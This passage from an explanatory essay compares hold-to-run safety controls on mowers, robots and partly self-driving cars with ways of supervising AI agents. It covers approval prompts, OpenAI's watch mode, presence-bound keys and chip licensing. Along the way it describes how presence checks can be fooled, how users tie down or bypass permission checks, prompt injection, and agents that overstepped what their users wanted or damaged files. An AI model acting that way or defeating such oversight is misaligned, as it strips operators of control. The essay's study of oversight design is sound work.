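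The bar detects only whether the operator is holding it, and the operator's feet are still free to move. The same standard therefore separately requires the back of the mower and the area around the discharge chute to be shaped so that they keep the operator's foot away from the turning blade. If a child runs up to the mower, the bar helps only if the operator sees the child and lets go, and even then the blade may turn for three more seconds.

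These requirements cover how a mower has to perform. Injuries also depend on whether owners tie the bar to the handle and on any other changes in mower design over the same years, so a drop in injuries after 1982 would not be enough to show that the bar caused it.

On cheaper mowers, releasing the bar stops both the engine and the blade, so the owner has to restart the engine. More expensive mowers make letting go less annoying with a clutch that disconnects and brakes the blade while the engine keeps running. CPSC suggests the clutch to buyers who collect their clippings, because they can empty the bag without restarting the engine. Both designs stop the blade within three seconds, but an owner who has to restart the engine every time the bag fills has a stronger reason to tie down the bar.

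### The robot switch that also stops on a squeeze

In normal production, an industrial robot can work with nobody near it. But technicians sometimes have to stand beside the arm, for example to teach it a new sequence of movements. They teach it with a hand-held control panel called a teach pendant, which has an enabling switch that lets the robot move only while the technician keeps the switch pressed.

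With an ordinary two-position switch, a robot stops if a frightened technician lets go, but not if the technician squeezes harder. In *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues describe a three-position switch developed at IDEC, a Japanese switch maker. The switch is off when nobody is touching it, on when somebody squeezes it lightly, and off again when somebody squeezes it hard, so either reaction stops the robot.

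The 1999 edition of the US robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06 cited experiments to justify the third position. A note quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, an equipment manual, says tests have shown that people may respond to an emergency by releasing an object or holding on tighter. Miyauchi and colleagues also mention work at a Japanese government safety institute. Neither the note nor their paper gives the number of people tested, how the experimenters startled them, or what share of them squeezed. This evidence is enough to justify a switch that covers both reactions, since the designer doesn't need to know which is more common, but not a switch that covers only one. A person who freezes and keeps the same pressure on the switch would not trigger a stop.

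The forces need careful tuning because teaching a robot can take a whole day, and technicians absorbed in the work may loosen or tighten their grip without noticing. Miyauchi and colleagues wanted the switch to be easy to hold but hard to squeeze past the middle position by accident. Holding it takes about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Squeezing it into the off position took about 15 newtons in their 1997 design and about 25 in a later one. The finger can also relax by about a millimeter before the switch opens. Like the slack in the Tangara's pedal, these allowances prevent false releases. They reduce safety less than the pedal's slack does, because fingers have to keep squeezing, and the hand of someone who faints will usually go limp.

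A technician who clenches the switch in fright will eventually relax, and the switch then passes back through its middle position. If that turned the robot on again, the arm would start moving just as the technician was recovering. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore requires that the switch not allow motion on the way back. In the worn copy of the Uzi described in the previous section, by contrast, a later squeeze of the grip fired the shot that the safety had held back.

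Under the American standard, the three-position switch became compulsory on new robots in June 2001. If several people need to be inside the danger zone, each must carry an enabling device. Only the person teaching the robot may direct its movements, but any of them can stop it. The switches now have their own international standard, IEC 60947-5-8, published in 2020, according to IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*.

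Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes the switch on a current robot. Letting go stops the arm but leaves its power on and its brakes off, so the technician can shift position and carry on, as a gardener can with a clutch mower. Squeezing tightly also stops the arm and puts the robot into a special stop state. The buttons are active only in manual mode, so in automatic mode the robot moves without anyone pressing them.

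A third position would not have solved the Uzi's problem. Shooters have to grip an automatic weapon firmly to control its recoil, so a hard squeeze can't serve as a sign of alarm. A third position also isn't enough by itself. Pressing the Tangara's pedal too hard applied the brakes, but the weight of the driver's legs fell within the range that let the train run.

### Where these controls work best

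Hold-to-run controls suit mowers and industrial robots because one person controls one machine and stands close enough to see what it is doing. Letting go stops the dangerous part within a few seconds. A stopped blade or arm usually does no more harm, so the operator has little reason to hesitate before letting go. On some other machines, and in some medical equipment, a sudden stop would itself endanger people.

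Trains meet fewer of these conditions. A train at full speed takes a long way to stop, and it is safe standing still only because signals keep other trains away from it. At Waterfall, the wreck caused the track-detection system to register the neighboring line as occupied, so the signals on that line turned to stop and halted a train approaching from the other direction. Without that system, even a pedal that worked perfectly could have left a stationary train in another's path. Perez therefore treats the railway as a networked stop, one that affects more than the machine being halted. He considers AI agents even less like an escalator with its red button, because stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

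The machines also differ in how long somebody has to hold the control. A gardener mows for an hour or so and has to be there anyway to push. A robot technician holds the switch while teaching the arm, then leaves the robot to run in automatic mode with nobody holding it. Train drivers have to keep signalling for a whole shift, and they are the ones who have wedged the pedal down with flagsticks, had sore legs and responded half asleep. Holding a switch for an agent that works through the night would be even more demanding.

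## Supervisors who are present but not paying attention

The hand that presses an Uzi's grip safety also aims the gun, and the hands that hold a mower's bar also push the mower. A person doing that much of the work has to pay some attention to it. As a machine takes over more of the work, the person has less to do, until they are only holding the switch. People can do that while daydreaming or reading their messages, so a held switch becomes weaker evidence that anyone is supervising.

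Partly self-driving cars are the closest tested comparison. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer, accelerate and brake, while the driver must watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. The operator of an AI agent has much the same job, because the agent chooses each action and the operator must notice the occasional bad one.

People find it hard to stay alert while monitoring automation. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites decades of research on this problem from several industries. Studies on real roads have also found that drivers handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when the car is steering.

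### What the steering wheel and the camera detect

Carmakers have mostly used two kinds of presence signal. The older one is steering-wheel torque, the slight twisting force that a hand usually puts on the wheel. When BlueCruise is in a mode that requires hands on the wheel, it shows a dashboard warning if the sensor detects no such force for 15 seconds, followed by more urgent alerts. The sensor responds only to the hand, so a driver looking at a phone can avoid the warnings by resting a hand on the wheel.

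The newer signal comes from a camera that faces the driver, which in effect turns the driver's gaze into a hold-to-run control. Ford mounts its camera on the steering column, and the software uses eye and head position to estimate where the driver is looking. Drivers count as attentive only while they look at the windshield. If they look elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car alerts them. If they still don't look up, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to a crawl or a stop.

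Tracking a driver's gaze measures attention more directly than sensing torque on the steering wheel, but a driver can pass the camera's check without watching the road. In early 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise hands-free in Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people in those cars. Neither the drivers nor the Mach-Es braked.

In San Antonio, the driver was looking mostly at the screen in the center of the dashboard. NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking away from the road. The car alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software treated any look at the road that it detected for at least 0.2 seconds as renewed attention, so each glance restarted its five-second count.

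In Philadelphia, the software recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. She was probably looking at a phone she was holding at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators tested another driver in the same position in the same model of car, and whenever he looked at a phone held there, the software recorded him as looking through the windshield. The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking and was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so a better camera might not have saved anyone.

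Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter test for its top rating. The car has to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A car that met this test would probably have detected that the driver in San Antonio was looking away. It is less clear that another alert would have helped, since he had already received two in half a minute and gone back to the screen.

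A driver whose mind has wandered may still be looking straight ahead, and a driver-monitoring camera can't detect the lapse. Similarly, a vigilance device on a train can't detect that the driver is responding to it out of habit.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Much of the evidence about false holds in cars comes from an investigation of Tesla by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA opened it in 2021 after a series of Teslas struck emergency vehicles parked on highways. Tesla's monitoring system checked for hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023).

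NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

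For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. A car at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters in five seconds. The investigators also looked at what drivers did before impact in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

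These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, but they did nothing about a hazard that many of them could have seen for several seconds. These were false holds, like a limp leg on a train's pedal, except that the drivers were mostly awake and could have stopped the car if they had looked up.

The investigation also found a problem with using the steering wheel as the sensor. A light twist on the wheel showed that the driver was there, but a stronger one switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who twisted too hard by mistake was left in a car that nobody was steering. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have switched off the steering without meaning to or without noticing, and 43 of those crashes came less than five seconds later.

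NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on the system's use. Other cars let the driver steer for a moment and then automatically resumed lane centering. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. In *EA22002 Close Resume*, NHTSA also blames a gap between what drivers expected the system to handle and what it could.

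These figures show that the hand signal could continue right up to a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. They don't measure how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because drivers who looked up in time don't appear among the crashes. They also can't give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police.

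In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. AgriNews reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, Recall Query opened*, the remedy was a software update that added checks on drivers who used the automatic steering away from controlled-access highways. The update could eventually suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

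Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 percent, had the update by January 2026. That figure counts installed software and doesn't measure whether drivers are watching the road.

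### What has happened since 2025

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash that happened while the driver supervising its Autopilot system was not watching the road. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

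The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in a federal appeals court and summarizes the Chamber's own brief, which argues that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, a company that relies on a person to supervise its machine may have to pay when that person predictably looks away.

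NHTSA has meanwhile turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate investigation of about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) explains that this second investigation concerns whether the system detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver. Even an attentive driver needs such a warning to know when to take over.

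After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cameras that add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. NTSB can only make recommendations, and it complained that NHTSA had made no regulatory progress on such standards. The European Union has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers since 2024, and extended the requirement to all new vehicles in July 2026.

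Collision Repair Mag reports that Ford said nobody had found quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the system in San Antonio did what its designers intended, just as the pedal at Waterfall passed its tests after the accident.

### Approval prompts and habit

Few AI agents have a hold-to-run control, so the best evidence about how people supervise them comes from approval prompts. Answering a prompt requires more of a person than holding a lever, because the prompt at least shows them the command they are permitting.

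Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts in early 2026. By August, Anthropic put the share at 97 percent. The company attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, took the 93 percent figure as an admission that the human check isn't working.

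A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users aren't paying attention. If 97 percent of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve that 97 percent. To distinguish attention from habit, someone has to insert a request that users should refuse and see who notices.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts.

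The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most prompts and blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

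In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. But few people seem to review that way for long.

Claude Code's users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39 percent of plans. A plan comes once and describes the whole job, so it may be easier to judge than a single command mid-task. But some of these rejections are probably just requests for changes, so they don't show that users would spot a dangerous plan.

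Attention doesn't help much if the approval prompt is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These are reports of damage, so they don't show how often approval goes wrong in ordinary use.

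By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. This has much the same effect as tying down the bar that a person must hold to keep a lawn mower running, except that Claude Code offers a setting for it.

### Watching and interrupting instead

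A more favorable explanation for the frequent approvals is that the agents may rarely need correcting, and experienced users may have found that watching the work and stepping in when needed is a better use of their time than answering prompts.

Anthropic found some support for this in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which compared newer and more experienced Claude Code users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

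Anthropic interpreted the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, since people who had stopped watching should interrupt less. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people check less at least partly because the agents have improved.

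An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the person was checking the agent's work. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Most of the other common reasons were that users wanted to take over or change the task. Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow is present, but may not have read what it was doing.

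Other things could also raise the interruption rate. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push beginners toward approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. And there is no record of whether a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns was watching during the other 91 percent.

The two explanations can both be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, offers a hypothesis for later studies to test: developers who watch and interrupt their coding agents look less closely at approval requests. If so, a high approval rate is poor evidence of whether someone is supervising. Interruptions are better evidence, because users interrupt in response to something the agent is doing.

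On balance, the planted commands are the best evidence here, because they test whether people notice danger. They suggest that people soon approve requests automatically when the requests arrive many times an hour and nearly always deserve approval. A presence signal would probably fare worse, since the operator only has to confirm that they are there.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

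Someone using AI agents can start many of them, whereas a driver supervises only one car. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. When the agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing it step by step.

If one person supervises 50 agents and each agent requires a presence check every ten minutes, a check arrives every 12 seconds on average. That makes 300 an hour, or 2,400 in an eight-hour day. With four agents, a check would arrive every two and a half minutes.

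If each check takes three seconds, the operator spends a quarter of the day on checks, and the gaps between them are too short for other work. But three seconds is only enough time to press a button. If the operator needs 30 seconds to see what an agent has done and decide whether it should continue, one person can supervise at most 20 agents, and only by doing nothing else. An operator who wants half the day for other work can supervise ten. These limits assume that no agent has a problem that takes longer to sort out.

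At one check every 12 seconds, the operator would complete 50 checks in the first ten minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had answered that many prompts caught about one in twenty dangerous commands. Responding became "second nature" to the West German train drivers, who had to do it only every 35 seconds.

Asking for more checks may make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request uses up. In the model, a system that refers more actions to a tiring person can be less safe than one that refers fewer, because the person starts approving everything. The study used real data on the agents' actions but tested no human reviewers, so the point at which more referrals start to reduce safety could be quite different in practice.

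Checking each agent once an hour would reduce the operator's load to one check every 72 seconds, but an agent could run for up to an hour after the operator had gone home. Alternatively, one button press could renew permission for all 50 agents. The operator would have no more to do than with a single agent, but an absent-minded press would keep all 50 running and a missed press would stop them all.

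## Signals that could show a person is still supervising a software agent

The Uzi's lever sits under the shooter's palm. The operator of an AI agent may be in a different city from the computer that runs it, so the presence signal has to arrive as data, which any program can send. A signal that replaces hand pressure therefore has to show that a person produced it, and preferably that the person was paying attention.

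### A live agent and a present operator

Software engineers also use the name "dead man's switch" for a monitor that checks whether a program is still running. The program sends heartbeats to a monitoring service, which alerts an engineer or restarts the program if they stop. Many products sold as dead man's switches for agents work this way. They are useful for detecting that an agent has crashed, but they can't detect that its operator has gone home, because the agent sends the heartbeats itself. An agent that is deleting the wrong files also passes the check as long as it keeps running.

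Proposals for new safeguards can invite the same confusion. Deochake (2026) ties the credentials of a group of agents to regular proof that the parent that started them is still running. This helps after someone shuts the parent down, but not if the parent is a program that nobody is watching. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) defines "presence" as the state in which all the conditions for using a digital key hold. Those conditions may concern only the software, such as whether the computer is running an approved version, so an agent could have presence in this sense with no person there.

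A buyer can test whether a product checks for an operator by starting a healthy agent and walking away from the desk. If the agent keeps running, the product has no such check.

### Watch mode

OpenAI has released a hold-to-run control for agents, though only for some websites. In January 2025 it launched Operator, a browsing agent that clicked and typed on web pages for its user. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, describes a feature called watch mode. On sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. A user who came back could keep the agent paused or monitor the task.

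The presence signal was an open page plus some recent activity. This measures watching poorly because people who are watching closely often sit still. Someone reading a long email that the agent has open may not touch the mouse for a minute, and the software can't distinguish them from someone who has left the room. A longer delay before pausing would reduce false releases, but the agent would run for longer after a real departure. False holds are also easy because, unlike Ford's driver-facing camera, the signal doesn't estimate where the person is looking. A user can leave the page open and nudge the mouse now and then while looking at a phone.

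It is hard to tell how much harm watch mode prevented. OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, and it made 13 mistakes. Five were hard to undo or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company estimated that its safeguards, mainly requests for confirmation, cut the risk by about 90 percent, but gave no separate figure for watch mode. I expect watch mode's share of that reduction to be small for mistakes like these. The agent can send an email with one click, so a watching user has to spot the wrong address before then, whereas a confirmation request holds the email until the user answers.

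The next version was stricter. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), once the agent was working in a sensitive context, such as a bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. This makes sense because an agent can read something private on one page and leak it on another. OpenAI listed watch mode as a defense against the agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the agent. It also listed watch mode as a defense against users who ask for something harmful. This is an odd use of a presence signal, since a user who wants the harm will be willing to watch. At most, having to watch would keep one person from running many such tasks at once.

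In October 2025 OpenAI brought watch mode to Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. The programmer Simon Willison tried it on GitHub, where developers store code, and on an online bank. He reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent kept navigating on both sites after he switched to another application. He compared watch mode to a car that requires hands on the wheel and said he wanted to see it working before he relied on it.

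This was one person's quick test. Perhaps neither site was on OpenAI's list, or perhaps the tab still counted as active while another application covered it. If the sites weren't on the list, the control never switched on, so there was no false hold. But the user was no better protected, and had no easy way to find out beforehand that the control would be off.

OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* gave August 9, 2026 as the target date for ending Atlas. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, but still describes watch mode further down. The replacement, ChatGPT Work, has a browser that runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone. The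 agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, for instance before it makes a payment. The guide doesn't mention watch mode, which seems to have ended with the two earlier products.

Guidance for developers who build their own agents has changed in a similar way. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide to an older model, tells them to make sure someone is actively monitoring the agent on sensitive sites. It suggests collecting "user impression data", which roughly means records of what appeared on the user's screen. But the guide's own sample program uses only an approval prompt, which asks the user whether to proceed, yes or no, before the program carries on. OpenAI's current guide for developers recommends confirmations for consequential actions and limits on steps, time or cost, and its safety advice no longer includes watch mode.

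The company has also started pausing agents because of what they do. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, an automated system halts a conversation with one of the company's Astra models if the agent may have misread its instructions while, for example, handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. This software-triggered kill switch can catch a mistake that the user is too distracted to see, but if it misses the mistake, the user's absence won't stop the agent.

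OpenAI has thus largely replaced a hold-to-run control with approval prompts and an automated kill switch, probably because an agent saves its user little time if the user has to watch it.

### Keys that work only while the operator is there

The software proposal closest to the Uzi's grip safety is probably a digital key that stops working when its owner walks away. *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (2026) describes the idea. Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, who all work at the company WinMagic, wrote the paper as a companion to their other draft.

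The signing key sits in protected hardware on the user's computer, and no program can copy it out. To use an online service, the agent needs a fresh signature from this key. The computer produces signatures only while certain conditions hold, which can include the presence of a verified person. When the person leaves, the computer stops signing and the service rejects the agent's requests. Nobody has to send a message canceling the agent's access. Similarly, the Uzi's grip lever both detects the hand and blocks the sear, so no signal has to reach another part of the gun.

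Nguyen-Huu and colleagues let whoever deploys the agent choose the conditions and how to enforce them. A camera, a wristband or a nearby phone could each show that a person is present, but each would fail in different ways. A phone left on the desk would still indicate presence while its owner is at lunch. If the phone's battery dies, the agent loses access even though its operator is sitting in front of it.

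Many services check the key only when a connection opens, so an agent can also keep using an open connection after the operator has left, without signing anything new. As Nguyen-Huu and colleagues point out, proof given at the start of a connection isn't evidence that the person is still there later. Requiring a signature for every request reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a program can prepare signatures in advance.

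This works best if the agent and the operator are at the same computer. For an agent running elsewhere, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues would have the user grant a temporary permission for each request, usable only by that copy of the agent. If the agent has to keep working while the user is unavailable, the user must authorize it in advance. The draft treats this as an exception that should be short and narrow, but working through the night is one of the main things people want agents for, and that work would routinely need the exception.

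Both documents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and the task force hasn't endorsed either of these. The August draft doesn't include a threat model, a description of the attacks the design should withstand.

### Approving one action with a fingerprint

A passkey lets people log in to a website with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The phone or laptop checks the fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs a one-time challenge from the site with a secret key that it never sends to the site. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes using passkeys to approve an agent's riskier actions.

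The operator first signs a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate expires. A separate program, the authenticator, controls the agent's keys, which the agent can't access. For a routine action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. For an action that needs approval, such as publishing a software package, the authenticator sends a summary to the operator's phone. The operator's passkey then signs a code computed from the details of the action, including the service's one-time challenge. The service can therefore reject a reused approval or one that belongs to a different action.

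This signal comes from the operator's own device, which senses a finger or a face at one moment. It is much harder to fake than a heartbeat because the agent has no access to the key on the phone. Each of the agent's signatures also carries two markers. One indicates that the action falls within the mandate, and the other that a human approved this particular action. A service can require the second marker.

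However, the mandate doesn't require the operator to keep holding anything. An operator could sign it and fall asleep, and the agent would continue routine actions until the mandate expired, so for those actions the mandate is a lease. If the operator doesn't respond, the agent is blocked only from actions on the approval list. A designer could turn the mandate into a hold-to-run control by requiring a fingerprint every few minutes, but an operator with 50 agents would then spend most of their time touching the sensor.

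False holds occur when the operator approves requests without reading them, and Ganesan accepts that approval fatigue needs testing with real users. A flat phone battery causes a false release, but a fairly mild one, because the agent can continue its routine work while it waits for approval.

Ganesan applies the design to five real incidents. In one, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' access tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their software. The design would have required a person to approve each publication and prevented the tokens from working on another computer. This seems right, but Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so there are no measurements of how well it works or how much it would annoy people.

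A simpler version reached customers in November 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet to some paying subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then authorizes the purchase with a method such as Face ID, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Purchases suit this kind of approval because they are infrequent and the user can see on one screen what they are agreeing to.

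### Permission that changes with the circumstances

Even if an operator is present and attentive when granting permission, the situation may change afterward. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating what an agent may do whenever the reasons for trusting it change.

The calculation starts from evidence, such as test results. In Shajari's notation, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if both Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ) are true, where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market then crashes, the tests are still valid because nobody has discredited them, but they no longer apply. The claim that the agent trades safely loses its support, and the company's policy may cut the agent's trading limit, require human approval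 or let it only recommend trades. The agent's authority can grow again when the evidence does, but never beyond a ceiling that the person in charge has set.

Each version of the agent's authority has a number, called the authority epoch, which rises by one whenever the authority changes, whether it shrinks or grows. In Shajari's example, the system authorizes an order in epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that compares the two numbers rejects the order instead of sending it under the old approval, and the agent has to seek authorization again under the new limit.

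With an ordinary one-hour lease, the old order could still go through if the hour wasn't up. The epoch check blocks it, provided the check happens where the order takes effect. The authority could still change between the check and the trade, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether the system can check the epoch number and commit the trade as a single operation.

This scheme tracks the agent's circumstances, mostly through monitoring software. An organization could add the operator's presence as another condition. The agent could then lose only some of its permissions when the operator left, whereas letting go of the Uzi's grip safety blocks the gun entirely. For example, the agent might no longer be allowed to place trades but could still study the market and prepare recommendations.

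A false hold would occur if circumstances changed in a way that nobody had arranged to monitor. A broken price feed could cause the opposite error by making a calm market look like a crash, which would cut the agent's authority while its operator was in full control. Shajari also warns that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if the system can't reliably observe whether it is met. An operator's attention is a good example of such a requirement.

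The evidence so far is narrow. Shajari tested the scheme only for trading, in prepared scenarios with a simulated stockbroker, including cases where the software had to reject out-of-date actions. Tests like these show that a program follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent harm in a real market.

### Chips that need a license to keep computing

The remaining candidate, offline licensing, controls the hardware the agent runs on. An AI chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid license, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until the owner gets another license. The licensing is called "offline" because the chip doesn't need a constant network connection. Someone could even deliver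 the license on a physical storage device, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

Because the license covers a set number of operations, how long it lasts depends on how busy the chip is. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a license for 10²⁰ operations in about 28 hours at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the license would last more than eleven days, and an idle chip would never use it up. Mark Nitzberg's proposed chips, which need a message every minute, would stop much more predictably.

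The chip checks for a valid license issued by a regulator or another authority. Release requires no action, since the authority only has to stop issuing licenses. A false hold could occur if a server renewed licenses automatically without human review, or if the owner had stockpiled months' worth of them. A failure at the licensing office would cause a false release and could shut down every chip due for renewal, stopping any useful work those chips were doing.

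Some of the parts already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a licensing design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in software. The chip would have to verify that the firmware is genuine, reject older versions that lack the licensing feature, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. These features are fairly common, and the paper estimates that existing chips with all of them could support licensing within a year. Attackers might still get around the licensing feature, but they might need expensive equipment and could struggle to do it reliably on thousands of chips.

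The licensing is only a proposal in all three papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes its version as a pause button for AI development. That version depends on manufacturers building it into future chips, which they would probably do only if a law or treaty required it.

These proposals mainly aim to control who can train powerful models and where exported chips end up, so they would be a clumsy way to supervise an agent. A chip in a data center may serve many customers at once, and withholding its license would stop all their agents. A valid license would show only that an official had allowed the chip to keep computing, perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing which agents would run on it.

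## How much an agent can do after the signal stops

When a shooter lets go of a full-size Uzi, at most one more round should fire. An AI agent can usually do much more after its operator has gone, because its permission outlasts the signal. An official who stops licensing a chip, for example, may have to wait days for the current license to run out. The harm an agent can do before it stops depends on how long its permission lasts and how fast it works. Designers can shorten the permission, but the agent will then stop by mistake more often.

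### Leases and heartbeats

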